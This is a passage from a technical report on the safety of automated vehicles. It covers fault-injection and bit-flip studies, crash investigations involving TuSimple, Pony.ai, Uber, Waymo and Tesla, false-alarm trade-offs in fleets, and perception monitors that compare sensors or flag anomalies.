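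A checker might use a simpler form of perception, rejecting any path that runs through a dense cluster of lidar points without identifying the object. It would then reject a path through an overturned lorry that the doer's neural network does not recognize, but it might also stop the car for a cloud of steam.

An imperfect checker can still be useful. If a doer proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 hours and the checker misses one in 100 such paths, a dangerous path goes undetected once in a million hours, provided that the two do not make the same mistakes. But the checker's false alarms can cause crashes by triggering needless emergency manoeuvres. If it rejects a safe path once in 100 hours, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day will make 100 such manoeuvres every day.

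Another, more complex approach has several complete driving systems check one another. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) provides some support for it. The paper examined more than 2,500 reports from 2021 of test vehicles in California leaving automated mode, along with road-test videos, and found that functional insufficiencies were a much more common cause than system faults. It then tested three driving systems, Apollo, Autoware.Auto and openpilot, in the same simulated scenarios. At times when one system could not cope, another could. In *The Safety Shell*, adding a third channel likewise let the car keep driving in situations where most other designs crashed or braked at full force, even though that channel had its own limitations. Such a design needs more computing power, and its checkers are as difficult to verify as the software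 they check.

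## How internal faults and false alarms cause crashes

An internal fault causes a crash only if the resulting error persists through every later step of the driving loop and makes the vehicle move wrongly when another car or a barrier is close enough to hit. When a later step cancels the error, engineers call it masking. Most errors are masked, so researchers who want to study the dangerous ones have to cause faults on purpose.

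In this method, known as fault injection, a researcher runs the driving software in a simulator, corrupts a stored number, a sensor reading or a command, and compares the result with a fault-free drive on the same route. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes two early tools for whole driving systems. AVFI changed values in the software to imitate hardware errors. Kayotee, the later tool, could flip bits directly in the processors. It also ran in a closed loop, in which the car's wrong movements change what its sensors record next. Without that loop, researchers can detect a wrong steering command but can't tell whether the car would have steered back.

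### Why most faults do no harm

The same research group then built DriveFI. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) tested it on two industrial driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo. They ran 5,000 experiments with random faults over several weeks. None produced a hazard, which they defined as coming within 1 metre of the obstacle ahead or drifting 0.8 metres from the centre of the lane.

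In one set of 2,400 experiments, researchers flipped bits in the graphics processor that ran the self-driving software DriveAV. About 7% of the faults made the software crash or freeze, which a watchdog or heartbeat can detect. Another 1.9% silently changed a command to the throttle, brakes or steering, and the car recovered every time. The remaining 91% or so did not change any command.

Jha and colleagues give several reasons why a fault may not cause a crash. The software recalculates its view of the road many times a second, so a wrong value is often replaced before the wheels respond. Filters blend each measurement with earlier ones, and the controller smooths sudden changes in its commands. Perception also combines several sensors, which can make up for an error in one of them. A brief burst of acceleration on an empty road does not bring the car near anything it could hit.

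The car can also correct a mistake after making it. In one run, the researchers corrupted the throttle command for 30 consecutive frames, or about 4 seconds. The car sped up, and the software then braked until it had undone the effect. In another run, with Apollo driving, a throttle fault of the same length occurred when the car no longer had room to stop and led to a hazard.

Errors that arise late in the driving loop have fewer stages left to mask them. In *VAP*, Wan, Gan and colleagues (2024) measured how often an error at each step of Autoware changed the software's final output. Errors in the step that calculates how to follow the path changed it 20% of the time, while errors in the last two steps before the command leaves the software changed it 71% and 80% of the time. Errors in sensing and perception changed it far less often.

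Protecting the three vulnerable steps also adds little computation, because each takes less than 0.1 milliseconds, compared with about 42 milliseconds for detecting objects in a camera image. Wan and colleagues therefore propose duplicating hardware for planning and control, and using lower-overhead software checks for perception. However, their measurements cover only random bit flips. Perception has other weaknesses unrelated to damaged bits, which duplicating hardware would not help with.

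### Bit flips in two driving networks

A lasting fault is harder to mask than one that disappears after a single calculation. A neural network stores what it has learned in millions of numbers called weights, which it reuses for every image. If a fault changes a weight in memory, the network uses the wrong value for every later image until the correct one is reloaded.

*Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks Within Autonomous Vehicle Software* (Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues, 2024) examines such faults in two networks. The first, Learning by Cheating (LBC), is a research system that drives without supervision. The second, Supercombo, is the network inside OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that works with more than 250 car models.

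LBC has about 21 million 32-bit weights, so any of 681 million bits could flip. Supercombo has 5.8 million weights and 186 million bits. The researchers concentrated on two flips in the same weight, because standard error-correcting memory can detect such a fault but cannot repair it. They counted 21 billion of these double faults in LBC and 5.8 billion in Supercombo. Those totals include each pair of bits twice, once in each order, but even half as many faults would take far too long to test one by one.

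To narrow the search, they estimated how much each weight contributes to the network's accuracy:

importance = (gradient × weight)²

The gradient measures how quickly the network's error changes when the weight changes slightly. A large weight with a steep gradient scores high because losing it would change the output a lot. The researchers calculated the scores from recorded driving, then damaged the 500 and the 50 highest-scoring weights in simulated drives. For comparison, they also damaged 1,000 randomly chosen weights.

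| Share of simulated drives | No fault | Random weights | Top 500 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBC: hazard | 0% | 5.9% | 12% | 14% |
| LBC: crash | 0% | 5.9% | 12% | 14% |
| OpenPilot: hazard | 0% | 2.6% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| OpenPilot: crash | 0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

A hazard here means following another car too closely or leaving the lane at speed. Most faults did not cause a hazard, even when they were in the most important weights. But every hazard in LBC ended in a crash, because LBC has no safety checks. OpenPilot has checks that return control to the driver, which happened in about a fifth of the drives with faults. Its low crash rate therefore depends on a human who is ready to take over, which a Level 4 vehicle does not have.

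The checks also worked less well against the more dangerous faults. OpenPilot's most common alert, which appears when its planner cannot find a workable path, came up in 19.8% of drives with random faults but only 4% of drives with damage to the 50 most important weights. A badly damaged network can apparently still produce a path that the planner accepts.

The position of the flipped bit matters as much as the choice of weight. In a 32-bit number, one bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent, which sets the scale, and 23 hold the digits. Flipping the last digit bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by less than a ten-millionth, while flipping the top exponent bit turns it into roughly 170 trillion trillion trillion. Schmedding and colleagues found that single flips in the exponent caused the most hazards and single flips in the digits caused the fewest.

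Such absurd values are easy to limit with a method called Ranger, which records the normal range of values inside the network and clips anything outside it. In two LBC models with faults in earlier layers, Ranger reduced the crash rate from 100% to 0%. It did little for faults in the last two layers tested, where the crash rate stayed at 100% for one and fell from 85% to 78% for the other. Clipped values in those layers go almost straight into the planned path, and a value at the edge of the normal range can still be badly wrong.

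All these experiments assume that the car keeps using the damaged weight. If the memory detects a double flip, the computer could instead stop and reload the network from a clean copy. The crash rates therefore apply to a car that does not act on its memory's error warnings, or one whose memory has no error correction. Triple flips can escape detection, and in LBC they were similarly dangerous.

### When the same fault becomes dangerous

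Jha and colleagues used DriveFI to find the moments when a single fault would matter. They defined the car's margin as

safety potential = free distance − stopping distance

and looked for situations in which a fault would turn a positive margin negative. In one example, a car is travelling on a motorway at about 120 km/h when another driver cuts in, which reduces the margin from 20 metres to 2. The researchers then raise the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car can no longer brake in time. With 20 metres to spare, it would have had far more room to recover.

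Testing every candidate fault in one scenario would have taken 615 days, so the researchers built a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how each part of the system affects the next, and used it to predict the margin after each fault. It picked out 561 faults in under four hours, and 460 of them caused hazards in simulation. All 460 belonged to 68 of the 7,200 video frames in three scenarios. One scenario had no critical frames because the other vehicles were all in another lane. In the other two, the critical frames included the first detection of a pedestrian and the start of braking.

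The 82% hit rate measures how well the search worked, not how often faults cause hazards. The injected faults were also severe, such as full throttle or a pedestrian deleted from the car's model of the street. Random bit flips may rarely produce errors that large.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, combined the two searches. They searched OpenPilot's most important weights for the bits that would push the predicted path furthest in a dangerous direction, then flipped them when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead or was near a lane line. Of 400 simulated drives, 85.5% ended in a crash, compared with 80.5% when they flipped the same kind of bits at random times.

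In these figures, the choice of bit affects the outcome much more than the timing does, although Zhao and colleagues stress how much the driving situation matters. Timing has less effect partly because their random times all fell between 20 and 40 seconds into the drive, when the car was already moving fast and getting close to the vehicle ahead.

When Zhao and colleagues damaged weights from the top 50 in the older way, hazards were no more common than in fault-free drives, whereas Schmedding and colleagues had found them in 22.7% of drives in the 2024 study. Differences between the two tests may explain this. Zhao and colleagues flipped only sign bits, which reverses a weight without making it larger, and did so partway through the drive. In the earlier study, the network was faulty from the start.

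The manoeuvre also affects how much damage a fault does. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which the driving software ran on a real vehicle-type computer connected to a simulated road. The table shows the share of drives that succeeded as the system lost more camera images.

| Images lost | Following a car | Sharp curve | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 100% | 97.1% |
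| 5% | 97.9% | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 88.8% | 54.6% |

A monitor with one fixed limit for lost images would be too strict when the car is following traffic or too lax when it is overtaking. Bit flips in the same system did the most harm in the control software and the least in perception, which agrees with Wan and colleagues' measurements in Autoware.

An internal fault can also give the planner false information about the street. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) injected such errors directly, without modelling the sensor or software faults behind them. They ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing an intersection without traffic lights. Without injected errors, the car crashed in roughly 1% of runs. Failing to detect a vehicle multiplied the odds of a crash by 5.2, and detecting a vehicle that was not there multiplied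 them by 2.2.

Rotating the car's view 25 degrees to the right, as a badly misaligned sensor might, multiplied the crash odds by 7.2. The same rotation to the left had no significant effect, probably because of the direction of the cross traffic. Delaying the data by 20 simulation steps did not raise the odds, but delaying it by 40 steps tripled them. Even the errors that caused no extra crashes brought the car closer to other vehicles, which a developer who counts only collisions would miss.

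### What simulation leaves out

These experiments estimate what happens after a fault, not how often faults occur. A single random bit flip in OpenPilot's network would have only about a 1 in 116,000 chance of hitting one of the 50 most important weights. To turn a simulated hazard rate into a crash rate, a developer would also need to know how often memory errors occur in real vehicles and how many of them error correction stops.

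The simulated traffic can also hide danger, because no vehicle followed the test car in DriveFI's scenarios. A fault that applied full braking could look harmless there, although it might cause a rear-end collision on a busy road. False alarms therefore look safer than they are.

Pure simulation also misses delays that arise when many programs share a real computer's processor. Yuan and Kurdahi address part of this problem by using real hardware, but preparing each type of fault by hand takes an estimated 12 hours. They trained a language model that writes the tests in about 10 minutes. The order of difficulty of the manoeuvres was the same in its tests as in those written by engineers, but its tests were milder in the hardest case. With 10% of images lost, 62% of overtaking drives succeeded, compared with 55% in the engineers' tests.

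Researchers can also inject only faults they have thought of. The bit-flip studies do not cover software bugs, yet IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* attributes the next two crashes to faulty software. One vehicle acted on a command that its software should have deleted, and the other shut down because of a fault that did not exist.

### TuSimple: an old command

On 6 April 2022, a truck with TuSimple's automated driving system was travelling on Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona, with a safety driver and an engineer in the cab. The truck veered left, crossed a lane and hit a concrete barrier. Nobody was injured.

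According to an internal company report cited in The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022), someone in the cab had not properly rebooted the truck's driving system before engaging it. The system then carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old and that the software should have erased. The command was left over from an earlier disengagement, according to the blog post *The TuSimple crash raises safety culture questions* (2022), and the truck was moving at 65 mph (105 km/h) when it began to turn.

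The old command was a latent error that had no effect while the system was disengaged. When the crew engaged the system, the truck acted on the command and steered at motorway speed. The barrier was only a lane away, so the truck had almost no room to correct its course.

TuSimple blamed the crew, concluding that the cause was human error. In its report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety agency, the company wrote that the computer had not been initialized and that nobody should have tried to activate the system. Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022) quotes both the report and the conclusion. TuSimple's founder and chief executive, Xiaodi Hou, gave the same explanation to investors and the press.

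Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told The Wall Street Journal that it was misleading to blame the whole accident on human error, because the driving system had turned the wheel. They said the truck lacked safeguards to prevent the crew from engaging a system that was not working properly, to keep the truck from executing a command even a few hundredths of a second old, and to block such a sharp turn at 65 mph.

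The two accounts largely agree that the crew skipped a step and the design allowed that mistake to affect the truck's steering. TuSimple's remedy supports the researchers' account, since the company changed the software so that a human can no longer engage the system unless the computer is fully functional. According to FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash*, the company later accepted that both its computer system and the safety driver were responsible. TuSimple (2023) announced in March 2023 that the federal trucking regulator had closed its investigation without penalties.

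An age limit on commands is the self-check that would have stopped this crash most directly. A command two and a half minutes old is 1,500 times as old as a 100-millisecond limit would allow. The part that controls the steering motor would have to run the check, because a computer that has not started properly may not run its own checks. The check would also have to use the command's original timestamp, not one added after the restart.

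Of the other two safeguards, a readiness check would have kept the system from engaging, and a limit on sideways acceleration could have rejected the turn without any information about the command's age. At 105 km/h, for example, a limit of 2 metres per second squared rules out any curve with a radius under about 420 metres.

The safety driver, who was the last safeguard, took over the steering, and the truck suffered only a scuffed left tyre and a damaged radar unit. This safeguard may have been weaker than it should have been. People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that safety drivers had complained that turning the steering wheel did not always switch the system off. TuSimple replied that it reviews the concerns its employees raise.

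### Pony.ai: a fault that did not exist

On 28 October 2021, a diagnostic checking the location data of a Pony.ai test car in Fremont, California, reported a mismatch and shut down the driving system. Less than two and a half seconds later, the car's momentum carried it into a street sign on the median. The car was damaged, but nobody was hurt. Pony.ai gave this account in its March 2022 recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016*.

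The diagnostic had wrongly reported a rounding error as a location mismatch. The error arose in floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for most decimals. Because floating-point numbers have a fixed number of digits, a computer must round many values. In a common version of the format, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004. If a program calculates the same position in two ways, the answers may differ by less than the width of an atom. A check that requires them to match exactly will report an error, so programmers normally allow a small tolerance, such as a centimetre.

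Pony.ai corrected the code that evening and updated all the affected vehicles the next day. Nearly four months after the crash, NHTSA told the company it considered the software to have a safety defect and asked it to file a report. The recall covered three driving systems.

The rounding error itself had no effect on the driving, so the car could apparently have continued safely if the diagnostic had not been running. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 35 metres in two and a half seconds, which is far enough to leave its lane if nothing is steering. A diagnostic that can switch off the driving system therefore has as much power to cause a crash as the steering software, and needs the same care in design and testing.

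DriveFI's random experiments would probably not have found this bug, because it required a combination of circumstances that the filing describes as very rare, and because the faulty component was the monitor itself. To find such bugs, engineers have to run healthy data through the monitors and look for false alarms. They can do this much faster with recorded drives than on the road.

### A one-in-a-billion false alarm

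A false alarm that is very rare in one car can be routine in a large fleet. The following figures are illustrative. If 3,000 cars each drive 12 hours a day and run a check 10 times a second, the fleet performs

3,000 × 12 × 3,600 × 10 ≈ 1.3 billion checks a day

If each check has a one-in-a-billion chance of a false alarm, and every alarm shuts down the car, the fleet will have about 1.3 needless shutdowns a day. With 100 different checks of the same quality, it will have about 130.

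A small test fleet could hardly detect the problem. Three cars on the same schedule would wait more than two years, on average, for their first false alarm from a single check. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a billion would require about 3 billion checks without a false alarm, which would take the three cars more than six years. The full fleet would complete that many in under two and a half days, but passengers and other road users would be exposed to the risk.

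Making a check less sensitive reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real faults. The next table assumes that a sensor's random noise follows a bell curve, that readings are independent, and that a real fault shifts them by four standard deviations. The check raises an alarm when a single reading differs from the expected value by more than the limit.

| Alarm limit, in standard deviations | False alarms per day in the fleet | Average time to detect the fault |
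|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 million | 0.12 s |
| 4 | 82,000 | 0.2 s |
| 5 | 740 | 0.6 s |
| 6 | 2.6 | 4.4 s |

None of these limits is adequate for a steering fault in a tight curve, where the car may have only a quarter of a second to react. The two faster ones would shut cars down constantly, and the other two would usually react too late. Waiting for several bad readings in a row improves the trade-off when random noise causes the false alarms. It might not have helped Pony.ai, because a programming mistake can produce the same wrong result every time the check runs.

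The harm a false alarm can do also depends on when it happens. If a readiness check wrongly refuses to engage the system in a parked truck, the company loses some time, so the check that TuSimple added can be very strict. An age limit on steering commands has to work while the truck is moving. If the limit is too tight, a brief delay in the truck's internal network could cut off a working steering system.

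Whether a check prevents more crashes than it causes depends on what the vehicle does after an alarm. In the fleet above, one check would cause about 470 false shutdowns a year. If 1 in 100 led to a crash, the check would cause about five crashes a year. If the fault it is meant to detect occurs once in a million driving hours, or about 13 times a year in this fleet, and half of these faults would cause a crash if undetected, the check would prevent six or seven crashes a year, slightly more than it causes. If 1 in 50 false shutdowns led to a crash, the fleet would be safer without the check.

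## How the vehicle misreads the road when nothing in it is broken

A vehicle can pass every check of its hardware and software and still hit someone, because those checks do not test whether it perceives the road correctly. External monitoring has no known correct view of the street to compare against, so it relies on indirect signs of error, such as sensors that disagree, an object that vanishes for no reason, or a scene unlike anything in the training data.

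Perception software may miss an object or mislabel it, and prediction software may predict the wrong path for an object. Labeling and prediction errors often occur together because the predicted path usually depends on the object's label. A vehicle may also leave its operational design domain (ODD) without detecting it, for example by driving into a closed lane.

### The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

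On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental automated driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. The car was following a test route with one operator aboard, and the woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. In its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data.

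| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None, at 44 mph (71 km/h) |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
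| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Can no longer steer around her; suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

The radar detected the woman when the car was about 110 metres away, and the system tracked her until the crash. But it never labelled her a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

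The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its label. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's past positions, so it treated a walking woman as stationary after each new label. If the label lasted for a moment, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane with the traffic instead of continuing across the road.

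Her past positions would have shown her moving towards the car's lane, however the system labelled her. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that the car could have used this information to stop in time. At 2.6 seconds before impact, it had about 50 metres left and could have stopped in about 42, even within the limits Uber had set on its braking.

Uber's software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and could increase its braking by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. If avoiding a collision required more than that, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. This delay began 1.2 seconds before impact. The operator was supposed to take over, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause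 needless extreme manoeuvres.

After the delay, the car still could not avoid the woman without exceeding its limits. Its design did not allow full braking just to reduce the force of a collision, so it began to slow gently and hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

Even without the delay, the car would have hit her at roughly 35 mph if it had started braking at 1.2 seconds and increased the force as slowly as its limit required. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph.

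The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and Uber had recalibrated the sensors five days earlier. A watchdog would have found the programs running, and two processors in lockstep would have produced the same wrong prediction. The software lost the pedestrian's motion history because it was designed to discard old positions, so the problem was a functional insufficiency rather than a malfunction.

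The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. She had looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. Uber contributed through inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. The NTSB attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

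That statement omits the software's limitations, although NTSB separately found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk they posed. Emphasizing the operator's inattention makes sense for a test car whose last safeguard was a person, but a driverless car with the same software would have had no operator to blame.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes. It also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe, and quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could increase. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, when Uber ran the crash data through the new software, the software recognized a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber ran this simulation itself. The new version also contained other improvements, so the result does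 not show which change mattered most. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis because they could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. The recall covered every Waymo vehicle that had the fifth-generation driving system and could use freeways without a driver.

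NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote, lists one incident on 11 April and five on 19 April in Phoenix. The cars did not recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area, all with the same software, drove between cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where work was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and its safety board decided on 8 June to issue the recall.

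Waymo says its software may have failed to recognize the construction zone in the Bay Area incidents, or may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, but does not say which. In the second case, a car could detect the cones correctly and still drive between them, perhaps to avoid something it ranked as more dangerous. A monitor that checks only for missed objects would not detect that mistake.

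The filing that NHTSA received on 17 June described the remedy only in general terms, but the amended version of 2 July gives details. The new software is better at recognizing construction zones and gives them higher priority. It also slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Slowing down is a reasonable response to an uncertain alarm because it gains time and does little harm if the alarm is false. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and to give remote staff more ways to help a car that enters one. It began updating the cars on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the updates by 29 June.

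Another Waymo recall, from May 2026, shows that detecting a hazard may not be enough. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the cars could detect a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road and slow down without stopping. NHTSA recorded that Waymo updated its maps and tightened the weather limits on its service while it worked on a permanent fix. These interim changes in effect narrowed the ODD.

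### Braking for a danger that is not there

Software can also react to a hazard that does not exist. In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating Tesla cars that braked suddenly on open highways while their driver-assistance systems were on. Drivers called this "phantom braking". NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) reported 354 complaints in nine months. By 4 May, when NHTSA (2022) wrote to Tesla for information, the agency had received 758.

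NHTSA closed the case more than four years later, in its *ODI Resume* (2026), dated 29 June. By then the case covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars and about 25,900 reports, most of them from Tesla's own records. Typically, a car on a highway lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, although the driver could see no vehicle ahead in the lane. That ranges from mild braking to nearly an emergency stop. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road.

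NHTSA noticed that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with a design change in mid-2021, when the company switched from combining radar with cameras to using cameras alone. Radar might have shown that a shadow was not an obstacle, but the agency did not establish that removing it caused the braking. Complaints also rose with publicity about the problem, so they are a poor measure of how often it happened. After Tesla changed its software in February and March 2022, reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

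The investigation found no collisions. The cars stayed in their lanes and kept enough distance from the vehicle behind to avoid a crash, and drivers typically overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. NHTSA therefore judged the demonstrated hazard to be low, but said that closing the case did not rule out a defect. That judgement applies to cars with a driver. In a driverless car, nobody can press the accelerator, so the braking continues until the software corrects itself.

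Uber had reason to worry about needless braking too. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. These collisions show how exposed a car is when it slows unexpectedly, although NTSB does not say that false alarms caused them. Uber's delay reduced that risk but made the car react later to real hazards. Better evidence about which hazards are real would let a designer reduce both risks.

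### Comparing sensors and moments

Disagreement between sensors can provide such evidence. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) borrows a theory from multiprocessor computers, in which processors test one another. The pattern of passed and failed tests can reveal which processors are faulty, as long as the number of faulty processors stays within a limit that engineers can calculate in advance.

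Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, applied this approach to Baidu's Apollo. Apollo produces one list of obstacles from its camera, one from its lidar, one from its radar, and a fused list that combines them. The researchers compared every pair of lists in three ways:

- Do both lists contain the same number of objects in the area that both sensors cover?
- Are matching objects less than 2.5 metres apart?
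- Do matching objects have the same label?

With six pairs of lists, this makes 18 tests. A single failed test does not show which list is wrong. If the camera's list disagrees with the other three while those agree with one another, the camera's list is probably wrong. Of the methods tested for finding the wrong list, the best was a factor graph, a statistical model that weighs possible explanations by how well they fit the test results and past data.

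In simulated scenes that included an overturned truck and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, the factor graph found 67% of the faults that occurred, and 85% of the faults it reported were real. A much simpler rule, which raised an alarm whenever any test failed, was better at detecting whether anything was wrong. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 77% for the factor graph, which sometimes dismissed a failed test as a false alarm. The simple rule may be the better choice if the alarm is used only to slow the car down.

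In a further test, a deer crossed the road in front of a car moving at about 30 km/h. The radar detected the deer and the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision, when the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. Then the deer moved out of the radar's field of view and into the lidar's. Neither the lidar software nor the camera software detected it, so their object lists agreed and the alarm stopped while the deer was still there. In ten repeat runs in different light and weather, the first alarm came 7.5 seconds before the collision on average, and there were no false alarms.

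A monitor that remembered earlier detections could have kept the alarm on after the deer left the radar's view. Antonante and colleagues also built a version that compares each sensor's output with its previous output, after allowing for how far each object should have moved. For the object lists, this raised the best method's share of reported faults that were real from around 90% to 97%.

In Tempe, a check that compared labels over time would have found repeated inconsistencies, starting at least four seconds before impact. But labels can also change for distant or partly hidden objects that pose no danger. Braking hard at every change would cause phantom braking, so a mild response, such as slowing slightly, would be more practical.

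### Looking inside the detector

When every sensor's software misses an object, comparing their outputs doesn't reveal the error. Some monitors therefore examine the numbers inside the object-detection neural network while it processes a scene. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) trains a second, small network to recognize patterns in those numbers that tend to accompany missed objects. The small network examines four successive lidar frames, covering 1.5 seconds.

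The test of the monitor used 6,019 frames from recorded drives. In 15% of the frames, the detector had missed at least one road user, or misplaced one by more than 3 metres, in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. The designer can make the monitor more or less sensitive, and the table below shows the results. The last column is calculated from the other two and the 15% share.

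| Frames with a miss that the monitor flags | Good frames that it also flags | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

At the most sensitive of these settings, the monitor would raise more than one false alarm a second, even at the data set's slow rate of two frames a second, and no car could brake for all of them. Using several frames instead of one raised the score only slightly, from 0.686 to 0.704, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector's own confidence scores did worse than guessing, at 0.436. An object that the detector misses may have no confidence score, and frames with misses tend to contain more objects, which makes a high confidence score somewhere in the frame more likely.

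Many of these misses would not endanger anyone, for instance when the car is about to turn away from the missed object. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) proposes a way to identify those that would. Once a monitor suspects an error, the method generates plausible alternatives to the perceived scene and calculates how much riskier the planned path would be in them. An error that adds little risk needs no response. In the researchers' tests, the method detected dangerous errors better than the other methods did, but it was slow, and the researchers had not yet combined it with a working monitor in a moving car.

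### Unfamiliar scenes and the limits of the ODD

An anomaly detector looks for scenes that differ from the training data, on the assumption that perception is less reliable there. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a Volkswagen ID.3 that combines an anomaly detector with a sensor comparison. Its "Function Monitor" compares the objects that different perception networks report, but only within a zone around the car that grows with its speed and braking distance, to avoid alarms about objects too far away to matter. Its "Anomaly Monitor" searches the camera image for anything unlike the training data.

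Each monitor was tested in one parking-lot scene. The Function Monitor's test used a poster of a car, fixed to a box and placed in the road. The camera network labelled it a truck, while the lidar network detected a few points and assigned no label. When the poster entered the zone, the monitor detected the mismatch and triggered an emergency stop. In the Anomaly Monitor's test, a person lay down in the vehicle's path. The training data did not include this posture, so the monitor raised an alarm and the vehicle stopped. After perception was retrained on the recording, it recognized the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm.

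These tests show that the monitors can work in a real car, but not how often they do. The researchers call the evaluation qualitative and report no rates of missed detections or false alarms. The design requires a majority of perception networks to confirm each object, but the test car had only two, so a disagreement could stop the car without showing which network was right. Retraining on one recording also does not show that the perception system would recognize a different person lying in a different position.

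After an anomaly, the full design would switch to a simpler program that groups lidar points by shape, treating rectangles as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians. Aslam and colleagues have not yet tested this switch. A person lying on the road might not fit the cylinder shape, but the program could still treat those points as an obstacle.

An ODD monitor checks a list of conditions rather than how familiar the scene is. The car can measure some of these conditions directly, such as its speed and its position on a map. Uber's software would engage only on mapped routes, but the operator had to judge whether the weather was acceptable. On the night of the crash, the car was within Uber's limits, which allowed it to drive in the dark on dry roads at up to 45 mph. An ODD monitor can only enforce the limits its designers have written down, and Uber's list had no entry for people crossing away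 from a crosswalk, although the software could not handle them.

Detecting other conditions depends on perception. If a car's software does not recognize a construction zone, an ODD monitor that relies on that software will report that the car is still within its limits. A road authority's list of planned closures does not depend on the car's perception, which is one reason for Waymo to improve its advance information as well as its software. But the list would not include cones that a crew put out ten minutes ago after a crash.

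### Does the monitor share the same blind spots?

Critics of learned monitors object that a network trained on the same data as the detector will have the same gaps. If that data includes no one lying in the road, the detector will miss a person lying there and the monitor will raise no alarm. As with redundant channels, the monitor helps much less if it tends to fail in the same cases as the detector.

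Suppose a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and its monitor catches 90% of errors in general testing. If the monitor also caught 90% of the detector's misses on the road, 1 pedestrian in 10,000 would go unnoticed by both. If it caught only half of those misses, because the same pedestrians were difficult for both systems, 1 in 2,000 would. Developers therefore have to test the monitor on the detector's actual misses, including those in conditions the training data did not cover.

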